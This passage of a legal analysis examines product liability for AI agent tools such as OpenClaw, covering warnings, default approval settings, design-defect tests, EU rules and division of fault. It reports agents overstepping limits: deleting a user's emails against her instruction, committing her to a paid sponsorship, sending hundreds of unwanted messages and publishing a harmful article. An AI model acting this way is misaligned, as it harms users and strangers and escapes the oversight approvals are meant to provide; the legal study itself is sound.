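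Experience changes how people supervise. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have stopped checking each step and instead watched the whole job, stepping in when something looked wrong. This may well be sensible, but it depends on somebody watching, and Heyneman was asleep when his agent agreed to the sponsorship in Davos.

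An approval request therefore helps a maker mainly when it is rare and concerns something serious. If a user has approved 200 harmless commands in a row and the next one deletes a mailbox, a court should hesitate to treat that last approval as a considered decision.

### Questions that decide whether a warning is adequate

Johnson's side described the warning he should have received. It would have told him that brazing refrigerant lines can create phosgene and that inhaling it can cause a fatal lung disease. It would also have told him to wear respiratory protection, and to stop work if he smelled fresh-cut grass or saw the flame change colour. Johnson lost because the judges thought his trade already knew about the danger, but the warning he proposed is a good model for people who don't know about it.

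A similar warning for Yue's case might say that the agent can lose an instruction not to delete anything during a long session. It would advise read-only access until the agent had worked on a copy of the full inbox, and explain how to use a phone to stop it. OpenClaw's general warning about what agents can do, given in its setup notice, would not have helped her much because she had deliberately given the agent access to her email.

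A court would also ask whether and when the warning reached the person who needed it. Wyeth's leaflet was accurate but didn't warn Davis, because it stayed with a bottle that Davis never saw. A notice shown once, during installation, can help the user choose which computer to use, but it is poorly timed for advice about deleting emails, which the user may not ask the agent to do until months later.

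The maker's other public statements also matter. A warning about the user's inbox is easier to dismiss when the maker's website promises to clear that inbox, much as the "KO Polio" posters made a warning about the vaccine easier to dismiss.

Finally, the claimant usually has to show that a better warning would have prevented the harm. Patricia Hamilton lost in Texas because she lacked such evidence. Several states make this easier by presuming that the claimant would have followed an adequate warning, unless the maker proves otherwise. The maker might then point out that the claimant had clicked through every earlier notice. Yue could answer this better than most claimants, because she had first tested the agent on a small inbox and had told it not to do what it did.

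## Decide whether settings meant for experts make the tool defective

A claimant who loses the argument about warnings can still argue that the tool's design is defective. They would argue that OpenClaw should not let an AI model run commands without first asking the user, regardless of the setup notice. To use strict product liability in the United States, the claimant must first persuade a court that software is a product and that people who give it away count as commercial sellers. Courts have settled neither point, but a claimant who fails on either can still sue for negligence.

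### Whether software is a product

Section 19 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption. Other things, such as electricity, count if their distribution and use are similar enough. Courts have mostly refused to extend the definition to ideas and words. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom pickers who needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia lost their claim against its publisher. But the federal appeals court suggested in passing that software that fails to work as intended might be a product.

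The leading AI case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after long conversations with chatbots on the app Character.AI. His mother sued the company, which argued that the app was a service. Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the product liability claims. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about ideas expressed in it. She accepted that the conversations might have done the harm, but reasoned that the alleged design defects had made them possible. She drew on *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), in which someone hit by a Lyft driver claimed that Lyft's app had distracted the driver, and a Florida trial judge treated the app as a product.

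*Garcia* is a ruling by one trial judge, who had to assume that the mother's allegations were true. In July 2025, Conway refused to allow an early appeal, according to National Law Review. The parties later settled, so no higher court reviewed her reasoning. The law professor Eric Goldman warned that early wins like this one may give claimants false hope, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*.

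AI companies still dispute that their tools are products. In February 2026 a San Francisco court grouped several claims against OpenAI as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Superior Court of California, 2026), but that title doesn't settle whether ChatGPT is a product. In October OpenAI told a federal court in Florida that ChatGPT can't be considered one, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. According to Chambers' practice guide *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), courts are extending to AI the focus on design that they developed in social media cases. That is a fair description of the direction, though most of the rulings have come from trial judges.

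Claims over agents fit *Garcia* better than many claims over chatbots. In May, Google asked a judge to dismiss a suit over a user's suicide, arguing that complaints about the design of its Gemini chatbot were really about its output (MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026)). That argument is much weaker when the output is a command that wipes a disk, because the command does harm without anyone reading it and being persuaded. A maker could still use the argument against Scott Shambaugh, because the words of the agent's article did the harm.

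### Whether an unpaid author is a commercial seller

Strict liability applies to people in the business of selling or distributing products. A comment in the older Restatement gives the example of a woman who sells her neighbour a single jar of jam. She is not in the business of selling jam, so the neighbour would have to prove that she was careless.

Steinberger's weekend project in November 2025 looked a lot like the jar of jam, except that he gave it to everyone. But Section 20 of the newer Restatement also treats a business as a commercial distributor if it supplies products without selling them, for instance to promote some other commercial activity. An example is a drinks company that hands out free cans at a railway station.

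OpenClaw now has a foundation and corporate sponsors, which puts it somewhere between these examples. Some of the sponsors earn money when people run agents, so a claimant could argue that the software is given away to sell model tokens. The maintainers could answer that the foundation sells nothing and that sponsors routinely support free software without becoming its distributors. No court seems to have decided this question for an agent tool. A company that charges for a packaged version would find it much harder to deny that it is a commercial distributor.

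### What remains in negligence

In October 2023, the judge in charge of California's coordinated social media cases ruled that platforms such as Instagram and YouTube were not products for product liability purposes, but she let the negligence claims continue. In March 2026, a jury in one of those cases found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design or operation of their platforms (Fortune, 2026). The claimant had used the platforms compulsively from early childhood. The jury awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages (Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026)). A company can therefore be liable for how it designed a platform even if a court rules that the platform is not a product.

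Volunteers can be sued for negligence too. Conway held that Character Technologies owed a duty of care because releasing the app to the public created a foreseeable risk that the company was in a position to control. OpenClaw's maintainers have less control, since each user runs a separate copy and can change it, but they do choose the default settings.

Negligence and strict liability differ less in design claims than their definitions suggest, because courts in many states ask whether a reasonable maker would have chosen a safer design.

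### How courts judge a design

In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the California Supreme Court gave claimants two ways to prove a design defect. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if the design's dangers outweigh its benefits. Jurors consider how likely and how serious the harm is, whether a safer design was feasible, how much that design would have cost, and how much it would have reduced the product's usefulness.

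*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that Adam Raine's parents rely on the consumer expectations test in their claim against OpenAI. The test suits dangers that people can judge from everyday experience, and California's courts don't allow it when jurors would need experts to tell them how safe the design should have been. A court could allow or reject the test in a case about OpenClaw. Most people have used computers that ask before deleting a folder, so they may well expect an assistant to ask too. But few have settled expectations about how a language model should handle a long conversation.

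An expert-only disclaimer can help the maker under this test if the ordinary consumer of OpenClaw is a system administrator who has read the setup notice, because that consumer expects the agent to run commands. The expectation is probably different if the ordinary consumer is a parent who installed it after reading that it could watch the school's emails. Evidence about who uses the tool is therefore as relevant to the design as to the warning.

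Under the risk-utility test, many states require the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design that was available when the maker supplied the product, would have prevented or reduced the claimant's harm, and would have left the product useful. A car that cannot exceed 10 miles an hour would prevent many deaths, but no court would expect a manufacturer to sell it.

The design must also allow for foreseeable misuse, such as standing on a chair to change a light bulb. Misuse may still reduce the award, and bizarre misuse can defeat the claim.

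### Why a warning does not excuse the design

*Uniroyal Goodrich Tire v. Martinez* (1998) is a difficult case for anyone relying on an expert-only disclaimer. Roberto Martinez, a mechanic, was fitting a 16-inch tyre to a 16.5-inch wheel. A prominent label on the tyre warned against doing this and against leaning over the tyre while inflating it, and showed a worker thrown into the air. Martinez did both, and the tyre exploded. The Texas Supreme Court upheld a verdict in his favour. Competitors had already adopted a stronger design for the tyre's inner edge.

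The judges followed a comment in the newer Restatement that requires a maker to design a danger out of a product if it reasonably can, rather than rely on a warning that leaves a substantial part of the danger in place. Warnings can fail because people get distracted and make mistakes even when they know better. The manufacturer lost even though Martinez was a professional and had the right warning in front of him.

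The maintainers' best answer is *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999), from New York's highest court. A reversing school bus hit Concetta Scarangella, who drove for the bus company. The manufacturer had offered a reversing alarm, but her employer had declined to buy it because the noise would annoy the neighbours. The court ruled for the manufacturer. It held that a product without an optional safety device is not defective if the buyer knows the product thoroughly and is actually aware of the option, the product is reasonably safe without the device in some normal uses, and the buyer is in a position to weigh the risks of going without it.

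OpenClaw's stricter settings are optional safety devices in much the same sense. An engineer who has read the security documentation, runs the agent on a spare machine and leaves the approvals off satisfies all three conditions. A retiree who had a stranger set up their laptop does not know there was a choice of settings.

### OpenClaw's default and its alternatives

OpenClaw has one setting for which commands the agent may run and another for when it must ask for approval. On an ordinary installation, these default to "full" and "off", so the agent can run any command without asking. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* (September 2026 version) calls this "intentional UX [user experience], not a vulnerability by itself". The maintainers are telling security researchers not to report it as a bug, which is reasonable. But calling the default intentional would not help them in a liability case,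 because makers nearly always intend their designs. The same page advises operators to assume that the model can be manipulated and to limit the damage it could then do, and a claimant's lawyer would ask why the defaults do not follow that advice.

The version matters because defaults change. An April copy of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, the documentation page on running commands, describes operation without approval as "now the default host behavior". The word "now" suggests that earlier versions were stricter. If they were, Summer Yue and Chris Boyd might not have had the permissive default when their agents misbehaved in January and February, or they might have turned the approvals off. The maintainers would also find it hard to argue that a stricter default was impractical if they had already shipped one. As of 25 November, the page still listed "full" and "off" as the defaults.

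In May, OpenClaw's security page described the permissive default and also offered a "Hardened baseline in 60 seconds", a block of settings to copy and paste. These settings block all commands, switch off the tools for files and automation, and allow connections only from the user's own machine. Pasting them is quick, but the agent can then do little except send and receive messages. A court would probably not require these settings for everyone, because the agent would lose too much of its usefulness.

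Less drastic alternatives exist. A preset called "cautious" lets the agent run commands from an approved list, asks the user about any other command, and refuses if nobody can answer. In May the maintainers also announced an "auto" mode in OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO*. ("YOLO", or "you only live once", is their name for running without approvals.) Auto mode works in stages:

1. A command that matches the approved list runs immediately.
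2. OpenClaw sends any other command to a reviewing model, along with details such as its arguments and the folder it would run in.
3. The reviewer may allow a low-risk command to run once.
4. If the command is riskier or ambiguous, or the reviewer is unavailable, OpenClaw asks the user.

In the announcement, the maintainers called running without approvals "too blunt as the only good answer for everyday use" and wrote that OpenAI already shipped a similar review system in its coding agent, Codex. A claimant would quote both statements because they come close to an admission that a safer design existed and that another supplier was using it, as in the tyre case.

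The maintainers kept the old default. They said that constant approval requests are "noisy for busy agents" and that running without approvals suits people who have already isolated the machine. They also wanted to protect people "without taking away operator choice". They were still testing auto mode in public and would consider making it the default for more users if it proved useful. In May these were good reasons to wait, because an untested reviewer can block legitimate work or approve something dangerous, and a maker needs time to find out how often it does either. The reasons get weaker as the months pass, particularly after an August release aimed at families. Operator choice is a poor argument for this default, because operators could still switch approvals off if they were on by default.

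Isolation is another possible alternative. Shapira and colleagues ran their OpenClaw agents on isolated machines, which let them choose the services each agent could reach. But the agents often got stuck during setup and needed human help, even in a project staffed by AI researchers. A maker could fairly say that most beginners would never manage the setup without a host.

### Whether a stricter default would have prevented the harm

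The claimant must connect the alternative to the particular loss, which can be difficult, as the OpenClaw incidents show. Command approvals cover commands, but not necessarily messages that an agent sends through a connected chat service, so they might not have protected Boyd's contacts. The hardened baseline also keeps messaging available.

Yue would have a better case if her agent deleted the emails by running commands. With the "cautious" preset, the agent would have needed her approval to run them unless she had already put them on the approved list. It is less certain that auto mode would have helped, because the maintainers' May list of what the reviewer receives did not include the user's conversation. A reviewer might have approved moving a few emails to the trash without knowing that Yue had forbidden it.

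A stricter default protects strangers only when users leave it on, and MJ Rathbun's operator, who told the agent to respond without asking, would very likely have turned off any approval requirement.

### A worked example

The case for a safer default depends on the number of novices, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose an agent tool causes an average loss of $10 a year to each expert and $100 to each novice. A safer default would prevent 80% of these losses but cost every user $20 a year in lost convenience.

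If *n* is the share of novices, the average loss per user is 10(1 − *n*) + 100*n*, or 10 + 90*n* dollars. The safer default saves 80% of that, or 8 + 72*n* dollars. It costs $20 per user, so it is worthwhile only if more than one sixth of users are novices. If all the users are experts, the default saves only $8 per user, and the maintainers are right to leave it out.

Now suppose each user's agent also costs strangers an average of $10 a year. The safer default prevents $8 of this, so the saving rises to 16 + 72*n*, and the threshold falls to 4/72, or about 5.6%.

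The threshold falls even further if experts can opt out. If we again ignore the strangers and every expert switches the safer default off, each expert loses $2 worth of time and effort over the year and gains nothing from the default. Each novice keeps it and gains $60, the $80 saved minus the $20 of inconvenience. The default is worthwhile if 60*n* is more than 2(1 − *n*), so *n* must exceed 2/62, or about 3.2%.

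| Invented assumptions | The safer default is worthwhile if | Novices needed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps the default | 8 + 72*n* > 20 | 16.7% |
| Same, with $10 per user of loss to strangers | 16 + 72*n* > 20 | 5.6% |
| Experts switch it off for $2; no loss to strangers | 60*n* > 2(1 − *n*) | 3.2% |
| Same, but half the novices switch it off too | 29*n* > 2(1 − *n*) | 6.5% |

The last row matters because novices may follow a video's instructions to turn off the approvals. Half of them then gain $60 and the other half lose $2, an average gain of $29.

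The maintainers could reply that novices can just as easily switch the protection on. If every novice did so for $2, each would gain $58 and the experts would pay nothing. The permissive default would then be better until novices made up half of all users. But if only one novice in ten found the setting, novices would gain only $5.80 on average, and the safer default would be better once they exceeded about 3.6% of users. So the maintainers' argument depends on novices knowing about a setting that experts wrote for other experts, when it is more reasonable to expect the experts to find it.

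The model leaves out a good deal. It treats a thousand small losses and one that ruins a family as equal if the totals match. It assumes that the safer default works equally well for everyone, although asking gives little protection to a novice who approves every request. Experts who switch the default off also consider only their own losses. If losses to strangers are $20 per user, an expert who kept the default on would prevent $24 in total losses for $20 of inconvenience. Only $8 of that saving would be the expert's own, so the expert would still turn it off.

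The legal result can also differ from the arithmetic. Strict product liability would generally exclude purely financial losses, such as Heyneman's payment for a sponsorship. Judges also don't usually ask juries to calculate *n*. They let each side argue about the dangers and benefits. A claimant who could show actual accident rates for novices and experts would have a great advantage, but no such figures seem to exist for OpenClaw. The maintainers would be best placed to collect them, although they can see only part of what happens on users' own machines.

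## Apply the European Union's product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), officially Directive (EU) 2024/2853, treats software as a product whether people install it or use it over the internet, a question American courts have not settled. The victim of a defect does not have to prove that the maker was careless, and the maker cannot use a licence to exclude the claim. But the Directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity, which may protect OpenClaw's maintainers completely.

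### When and where the rules apply

The new rules cover products first supplied on the EU market after 8 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date from 9 December to 8 December. Products supplied earlier stay under a 1985 directive, which did not mention software or deleted data.

Directives work through national laws, and many countries are late. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a late-summer survey by the law firm Reed Smith, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished putting the directive into national law. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, and *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reported that the law keeps the open-source exemption. Austria's consultation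 on a draft ended on 12 November, but the government had sent no bill to parliament by 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

The delay matters to victims because the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held in *Faccini Dori* (1994) that a consumer could not rely on a directive against a private company if the country had not yet turned it into national law. National judges must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as its wording allows, and a victim may be able to claim compensation from the state. But a person injured by an agent in Munich on 10 December could have a much simpler case than someone injured in Madrid the same day.

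### Which losses count

Any natural person can claim, including a stranger who never used the tool. A company cannot claim for its own losses, though an insurer that has paid a victim may take over the victim's claim.

The Directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. Claimants can recover the financial losses that follow, such as medical bills, lost wages or the cost of restoring files. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, note that property damage of any amount counts. Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law.

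The Directive excludes data that the owner uses even partly for work, whereas it excludes other property only if the owner uses it exclusively for work. If an agent permanently disabled a laptop that a freelancer used for both work and watching films, she could claim for the laptop, but not for a folder of notes that she used partly for her job. According to the preamble, lawmakers wanted to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits. The exception for data will probably remove a lot of claims, because many people who give an agent access to their files do so for work.

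The destruction of data does not automatically count as a financial loss if the victim can recover the data for free, for example from a backup. A leak does not destroy data, so if an agent sends someone's medical file to the wrong person, the leak alone is not covered damage, though data protection law may provide compensation.

The table applies these rules to the 2026 incidents and two invented cases. It assumes that all of them happened in the EU under the new rules and that a commercial maker supplied a defective tool.

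| Loss | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Summer Yue's deleted emails | Only private emails that she could not recover for free | Data used for work does not count |
| Sebastian Heyneman's nearly 4,000 euros | No | Pure economic loss |
| Unwanted messages to Chris Boyd's wife and contacts | No | Annoyance is not on the list |
| Scott Shambaugh's reputation | No, unless he suffered medically recognised psychological harm | Reputation is not on the list |
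| The gym customer's place on the waiting list | No | Pure economic loss, if any |
| The gym's costs | No | A company cannot claim for its own losses |
| An illness that gets worse because an agent cancelled an appointment | Yes | Personal injury |
| Family photos with no backup | Yes | Private data, though their sentimental value depends on national law |

For most of the real victims, then, the new rules would change nothing. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about money and also reports a warning by JPMorgan Chase on 13 October that customers who give an agent their login details will bear the losses. A European who lost money this way would have to claim under some other law. The EU has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, and lawmakers are split over reviving such rules, according to Stanciuc's *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026).

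### Whether the agent is defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people have a right to expect or that the law requires. The expectations are those of the public at large, so an unusually trusting claimant gets no extra protection. Article 7 lists circumstances for the court to consider, and an expert-only disclaimer could be relevant to several of them.

One factor is the "specific needs of the group of users for whose use the product is intended". A maker would argue that experts need less protection than beginners. That is fair if the tool reaches only experts, because the public does not expect laboratory equipment to be safe in a kitchen. But in the best-known European case, *Boston Scientific* (2015), the Court of Justice relied on the intended group to require more safety. It reasoned that patients with pacemakers and implanted defibrillators could expect an especially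 high level of safety because they were so vulnerable.

Article 7 also requires the court to consider reasonably foreseeable use. According to the preamble, this includes "misuse that is not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a machine operator's lapse in concentration or the behaviour of children. A user who approves the fortieth request of the day without reading it is much like the distracted machine operator. A beginner who ignores an expert-only notice is a harder case, because disregarding a clear instruction may be unreasonable, though less so if the maker advertised to beginners.

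According to the preamble, warnings "cannot be considered sufficient to make an otherwise defective product safe", and a maker cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. A preamble guides judges but does not bind them as an article does, and Article 7 includes labelling and instructions among the circumstances to consider when deciding whether a product is defective. So a warning still has some weight, especially if nobody could remove the danger without making the tool useless. It would help little if the maker warned that an agent might delete files but left out a simple confirmation step that would have prevented the deletion.

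Another part of Article 7 would give the maker some help, because the later release of a better product or an update does not by itself prove that the earlier version was defective. The addition of OpenClaw's "auto" mode, which sends many commands to a reviewing model, would therefore not be enough alone to show that earlier versions were defective.

Timing may help the claimant. A maker who can still send updates keeps control of the product, and the court considers the moment when that control ended as well as the moment of first supply. The maker of a constantly updated tool would struggle to argue that judges should look only at the small group of developers who used the first version.

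### How the claimant proves it

The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the Directive makes this easier. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the maker to hand over relevant evidence. If the maker fails to do so, the court presumes that the product is defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if the damage came from an obvious malfunction during reasonably foreseeable use, such as the preamble's example of a glass bottle that explodes.

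Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect. The court also presumes a defect, or the causal link, if the claimant shows that it is likely and the case is so complex that proof remains excessively difficult even after the maker has disclosed its evidence. A person suing over an AI system can show that proof is difficult without explaining how the model works. According to Reed Smith, Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that might make this presumption easier to obtain, and courts may have to decide whether the Directive permits that.

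Suppose a family pays a host for an agent and asks the agent to remove duplicate photos. The agent deletes the whole collection, and there is no backup. The family would call this an obvious malfunction, while the host might say the request was ambiguous. If the judge was unsure, the family could demand the host's records of what the agent received and did. If the records did not explain the deletion, the family would need to show only that a defect was likely for the court to presume one. The host could still rebut that presumption, perhaps with a log showing that someone had approved the deletion of the entire folder.

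The imbalance of information is smaller when people run OpenClaw themselves. The code is public, and much of the evidence is on the user's own computer. A defendant who shows a need for that evidence can ask the court to order the user to disclose it. But both sides may be unable to explain why a third company's model issued a particular command.

### Who is liable, and what reduces the claim

The main defendant is the manufacturer, which includes a business that puts its own name on someone else's product. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If no responsible business in the EU can be found, the victim can ask a distributor to name one or to name its own supplier. The distributor becomes liable if it does neither within a month of the request.

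An online service counts as part of a product if the product needs it to work and the manufacturer controls it. The AI model could be such a service. A host that bundles a model with its agent would probably be liable for the model's defects, because it chose the model for its customers. OpenClaw lets users pick a model, and under the preamble, a manufacturer does not consent to a connection merely by making it possible or by recommending certain brands. So even if the exemption did not protect the maintainers, they could argue that they did not control the model the user chose.

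The "as is" clause has no effect here because, under Article 15, liability to the injured person cannot be "limited or excluded by a contractual provision". National law cannot limit it either, so the lighter German standard for gifts does not apply.

A disclaimer has more effect on whether the injured person was at fault. Article 13 allows a court to reduce the compensation, even to nothing, if the injured person was also at fault. A host could argue that a florist contributed to her own loss if she confirmed that she understood "security hardening" and then gave the agent every password she had. The argument would be weaker if the notice did not describe the danger that caused the loss.

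That argument works only against the person at fault. If a defective agent injures a stranger, the user's carelessness counts as the act of a third party, which does not reduce the maker's liability to the victim. The same is true of an attack that hides instructions in an email. This is a considerable burden for makers of agent tools, because such prompt injection is one of the best-known dangers of these tools.

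Makers also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the maker controlled the product. Most countries surveyed by Freeman and colleagues were keeping this defence, but Finland was not. It would not help makers much with prompt injection, because that defect is already well known, even though nobody can fix it.

### The open-source exemption

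Under Article 2(2), the Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied "outside the course of ...". The Directive does not define commercial activity, but the European Commission's general guide to product rules, the Blue Guide, describes it as supply in a business-related context. The guide recommends judging each case by factors such as how regularly the supplier provides the product and what the supplier intends.

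Under the Directive's preamble, contributing code or putting software in an open repository such as GitHub does not count as supplying a product unless it happens in the course of a commercial activity. Supply by a non-profit organisation is in principle not commercial. Supply for a price is commercial, and so is supply in exchange for personal data, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. A project can therefore collect crash reports to fix security holes and stay within the exemption, but it falls outside the exemption if it requires users to share their chat history for advertising.

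The preamble does not mention donations, sponsors or paid support. It says that free products supplied in "a sponsoring campaign" fall under the Directive, but this refers to a business giving away products as promotion, not a company donating to a software project.

The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, uses the same idea of commercial activity but describes it in more detail. A late draft treated donations above a project's costs as a possible sign of commerce (kemitchell, 2024, *Free and Open in the Latest Draft*), but accepted donations taken without intending to make a profit. The final preamble kept both points and also treats paid technical support as a sign of commerce if the price exceeds actual costs. OpenForum Europe (2023), a group that promotes open technology, welcomed the clarification that how development is financed should not decide whether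 the supply is commercial. Open Source For You's *EU Clarifies CRA Rules For Non Commercial Open Source* reports that the Commission's guidance counts paid enterprise editions, and services that a maker monetises through the software, as commercial.

Courts will probably look to these rules when they interpret the Directive, because its preamble calls for consistency with other product laws, but they don't have to follow them. The Cyber Resilience Act sets out who must do security work and paperwork in advance, whereas the Directive governs whether an injured person gets compensation. A judge hearing an injured person's claim may therefore read an exemption more narrowly.

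The easiest case is an unpaid maintainer who fixes OpenClaw bugs in the evenings, because they contribute code and supply nothing commercially. A donation button that covers server bills should not change this. Selling a "pro" version with extra features, or earning a good living from support contracts for the tool, would. Steinberger's weekend project in November 2025 would very likely have been exempt.

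The OpenClaw foundation is also likely to be exempt if it only publishes free software and spends its sponsors' money on development. Corporate sponsorship alone does not make the supply commercial. A claimant would look for something the sponsors received in return. If a model company paid the foundation for each new customer, or to be the default model, the foundation would be earning money from supplying the tool, and its case for exemption would be much weaker. There is no public evidence of such a deal.

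A company that publishes its own open-source agent to sell access to its models has a weak case for the exemption, because the Directive covers products supplied in the course of a business even when they are free.

A paid host clearly acts commercially. Under the preamble, when a manufacturer builds exempt free software into a product that it sells, the victim can sue the manufacturer for a defect in that software, but not the people who wrote it, because they never placed anything on the market. This division is sensible because the host chose the software, earns money from it and can test it, insure against accidents and include the cost in its price. The preamble also makes it very difficult for a host to argue that the exemption's words "developed or supplied" cover its service because volunteers "developed" the code outside commerce.

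A technician who charges for a home visit and installs an unmodified copy is harder to classify. The technician sells a service and has not built or branded a product. A claimant might argue that the technician, as the first person to supply OpenClaw commercially, is its importer or distributor. The technician might reply that the customer got the software directly from an exempt project and paid only for help. The Directive does not clearly resolve this, and the person with the ruined files may find that nobody is liable under it.

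Maintainers could also argue that they publish only source code, which the preamble classes as information rather than a product. This argument is weak for OpenClaw because its installer delivers a ready-to-run program.

### Whether an update brings an older tool under the new rules

OpenClaw's maintainers release new versions every few days, and a commercial tool may change just as quickly. Under the Directive, an update creates a new product only if it is a "substantial modification", in which case the modified product counts as supplied on the date of the change.

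Unless other product safety rules set their own test, the change must meet two conditions. It must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the maker's first risk assessment did not foresee. It must also create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard or increase the risk. Fixing a calendar add-on that crashes would not qualify. An update that let a calendar assistant spend money probably would, if the maker had not planned for it. Switching the default from asking for approval to never asking increases the risk, but the parties could dispute whether it alters the product's performance.

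So a customer who subscribed to a hosted agent in March 2026 would not come under the new rules merely because the agent updated itself in January 2027. A customer who first signs up in January 2027 has a better argument, though it is unclear whether each new copy of an old version counts as a separate product. Each kettle that leaves the factory does, but a software maker could say that it supplied the version once, on the day of its release.

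Under the same provisions, a manufacturer that still controls a product can also be liable if it fails to provide an update necessary for safety. According to the preamble, the Directive imposes no general obligation to provide updates, and an owner who neglects to install one may lose some or all of the compensation. The right to compensation generally ends ten years after supply, and a substantial modification restarts that period.

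### The Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act

Both laws are regulations, so they apply without national legislation. They mainly create duties that authorities enforce, but a breach can help a victim who sues under the Directive. If the broken rule was meant to prevent the damage that occurred, the court presumes that the product was defective.

The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer must give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a weakness in its product, and a full notification within 72 hours, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). When the main security requirements take effect on 11 December 2027, manufacturers will also have to assess the risks of foreseeable use, tell users about significant risks from foreseeable misuse,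 and supply products with secure default settings. A host that sold OpenClaw with approvals switched off would have to show that this default was secure, and an expert-only notice would be a weak justification for it.

The manufacturer's duties do not cover open-source software that its makers do not monetise. The Act has a separate category, the open-source software steward, for organisations that give lasting support to free software intended for commercial use. A steward must have a documented cybersecurity policy, according to Springlex's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards*. The OpenClaw foundation may well be a steward, since cloud companies build on its code. Stewards have much lighter duties than manufacturers and do not face the Act's fines.

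The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their use. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reported that authorities began enforcing it, along with new transparency rules, on 2 August. Amendments in 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety laws. Those rules will require providers to manage the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the Act defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. A provider could not meet that duty just by stating that the system was for experts.

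This duty would not apply to an agent that sorts a family's email, because that use is not high-risk. It could apply to a company that used the same agent to reject job applicants. The AI Act also exempts open-source systems, unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to the transparency rules. One of those rules requires providers to design AI systems so that people who deal with them directly know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. That rule could apply when an agent emails a dentist to move an appointment, if the tool has a provider as the Act defines the term. For an unpaid open-source project, that again depends partly on whether anyone supplies the tool commercially.

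## Divide responsibility among maker, host, model company and user

When several parties contribute to a loss, courts usually divide it among them under long-standing and fairly clear rules. No court has yet settled how to do this for an AI agent. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that Anthropic describes liability for autonomous AI as an open legal question.

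Suppose a florist pays a host to run an agent, the agent switches off her cold room, and $10,000 worth of flowers die. A jury puts 50% of the blame on the host, 20% on the tool's maintainers and 30% on the florist.

- Comparative fault reduces her award by her own share, to $7,000.
- Joint liability lets her collect the whole $7,000 from either defendant.
- Contribution lets a host that has paid the $7,000 recover $2,000 of it from the maintainers.
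- Indemnity moves the entire cost, so a host that had promised to cover the maintainers' liabilities would bear all $7,000.

The promise that Apache 2.0 requires from sellers of warranties is an indemnity, and the MIT licence has no equivalent.

The result depends heavily on the state. California keeps joint liability for financial losses but not for pain and suffering, and many other states have restricted it further. In most states a claim fails once the claimant's share of the blame reaches or passes one half. In North Carolina, where Chris Boyd's agent sent out its 500 messages, any fault by the claimant generally defeats a negligence claim, so the florist would get nothing there.

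### What each party controls

The user chooses the task, the accounts the agent can reach and whether anybody watches it. A jury could blame a user for handing over a password the agent did not need, or for leaving an agent running after it had misbehaved, as MJ Rathbun's operator did. In a business, these choices often belong to several people. *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* (Hennis, 2026) gives the example of a sales team that asks an agent to merge duplicate customer records and loses a customer's history. Hennis attributes any fault in the merging logic to the developer, but blames the team for granting access without a review step and not testing the instruction.

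A host decides which version of the agent its customers run, what permissions the agent has, and whether customers see the maker's warning. The host can also correct a dangerous setting for all of them at once. A host that switches off approvals and advertises to people without technical skills has made the most important decisions itself, and it will struggle to blame the maintainers for them. A technician who only installs an ordinary copy controls very little afterwards, so any blame would mostly concern the settings chosen during installation.

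The maintainers write the default settings, the approval system and the warnings, and they decide what the software does with old instructions when a conversation gets too long. They don't choose the task or the model, and they can't stop an agent running on someone else's computer.

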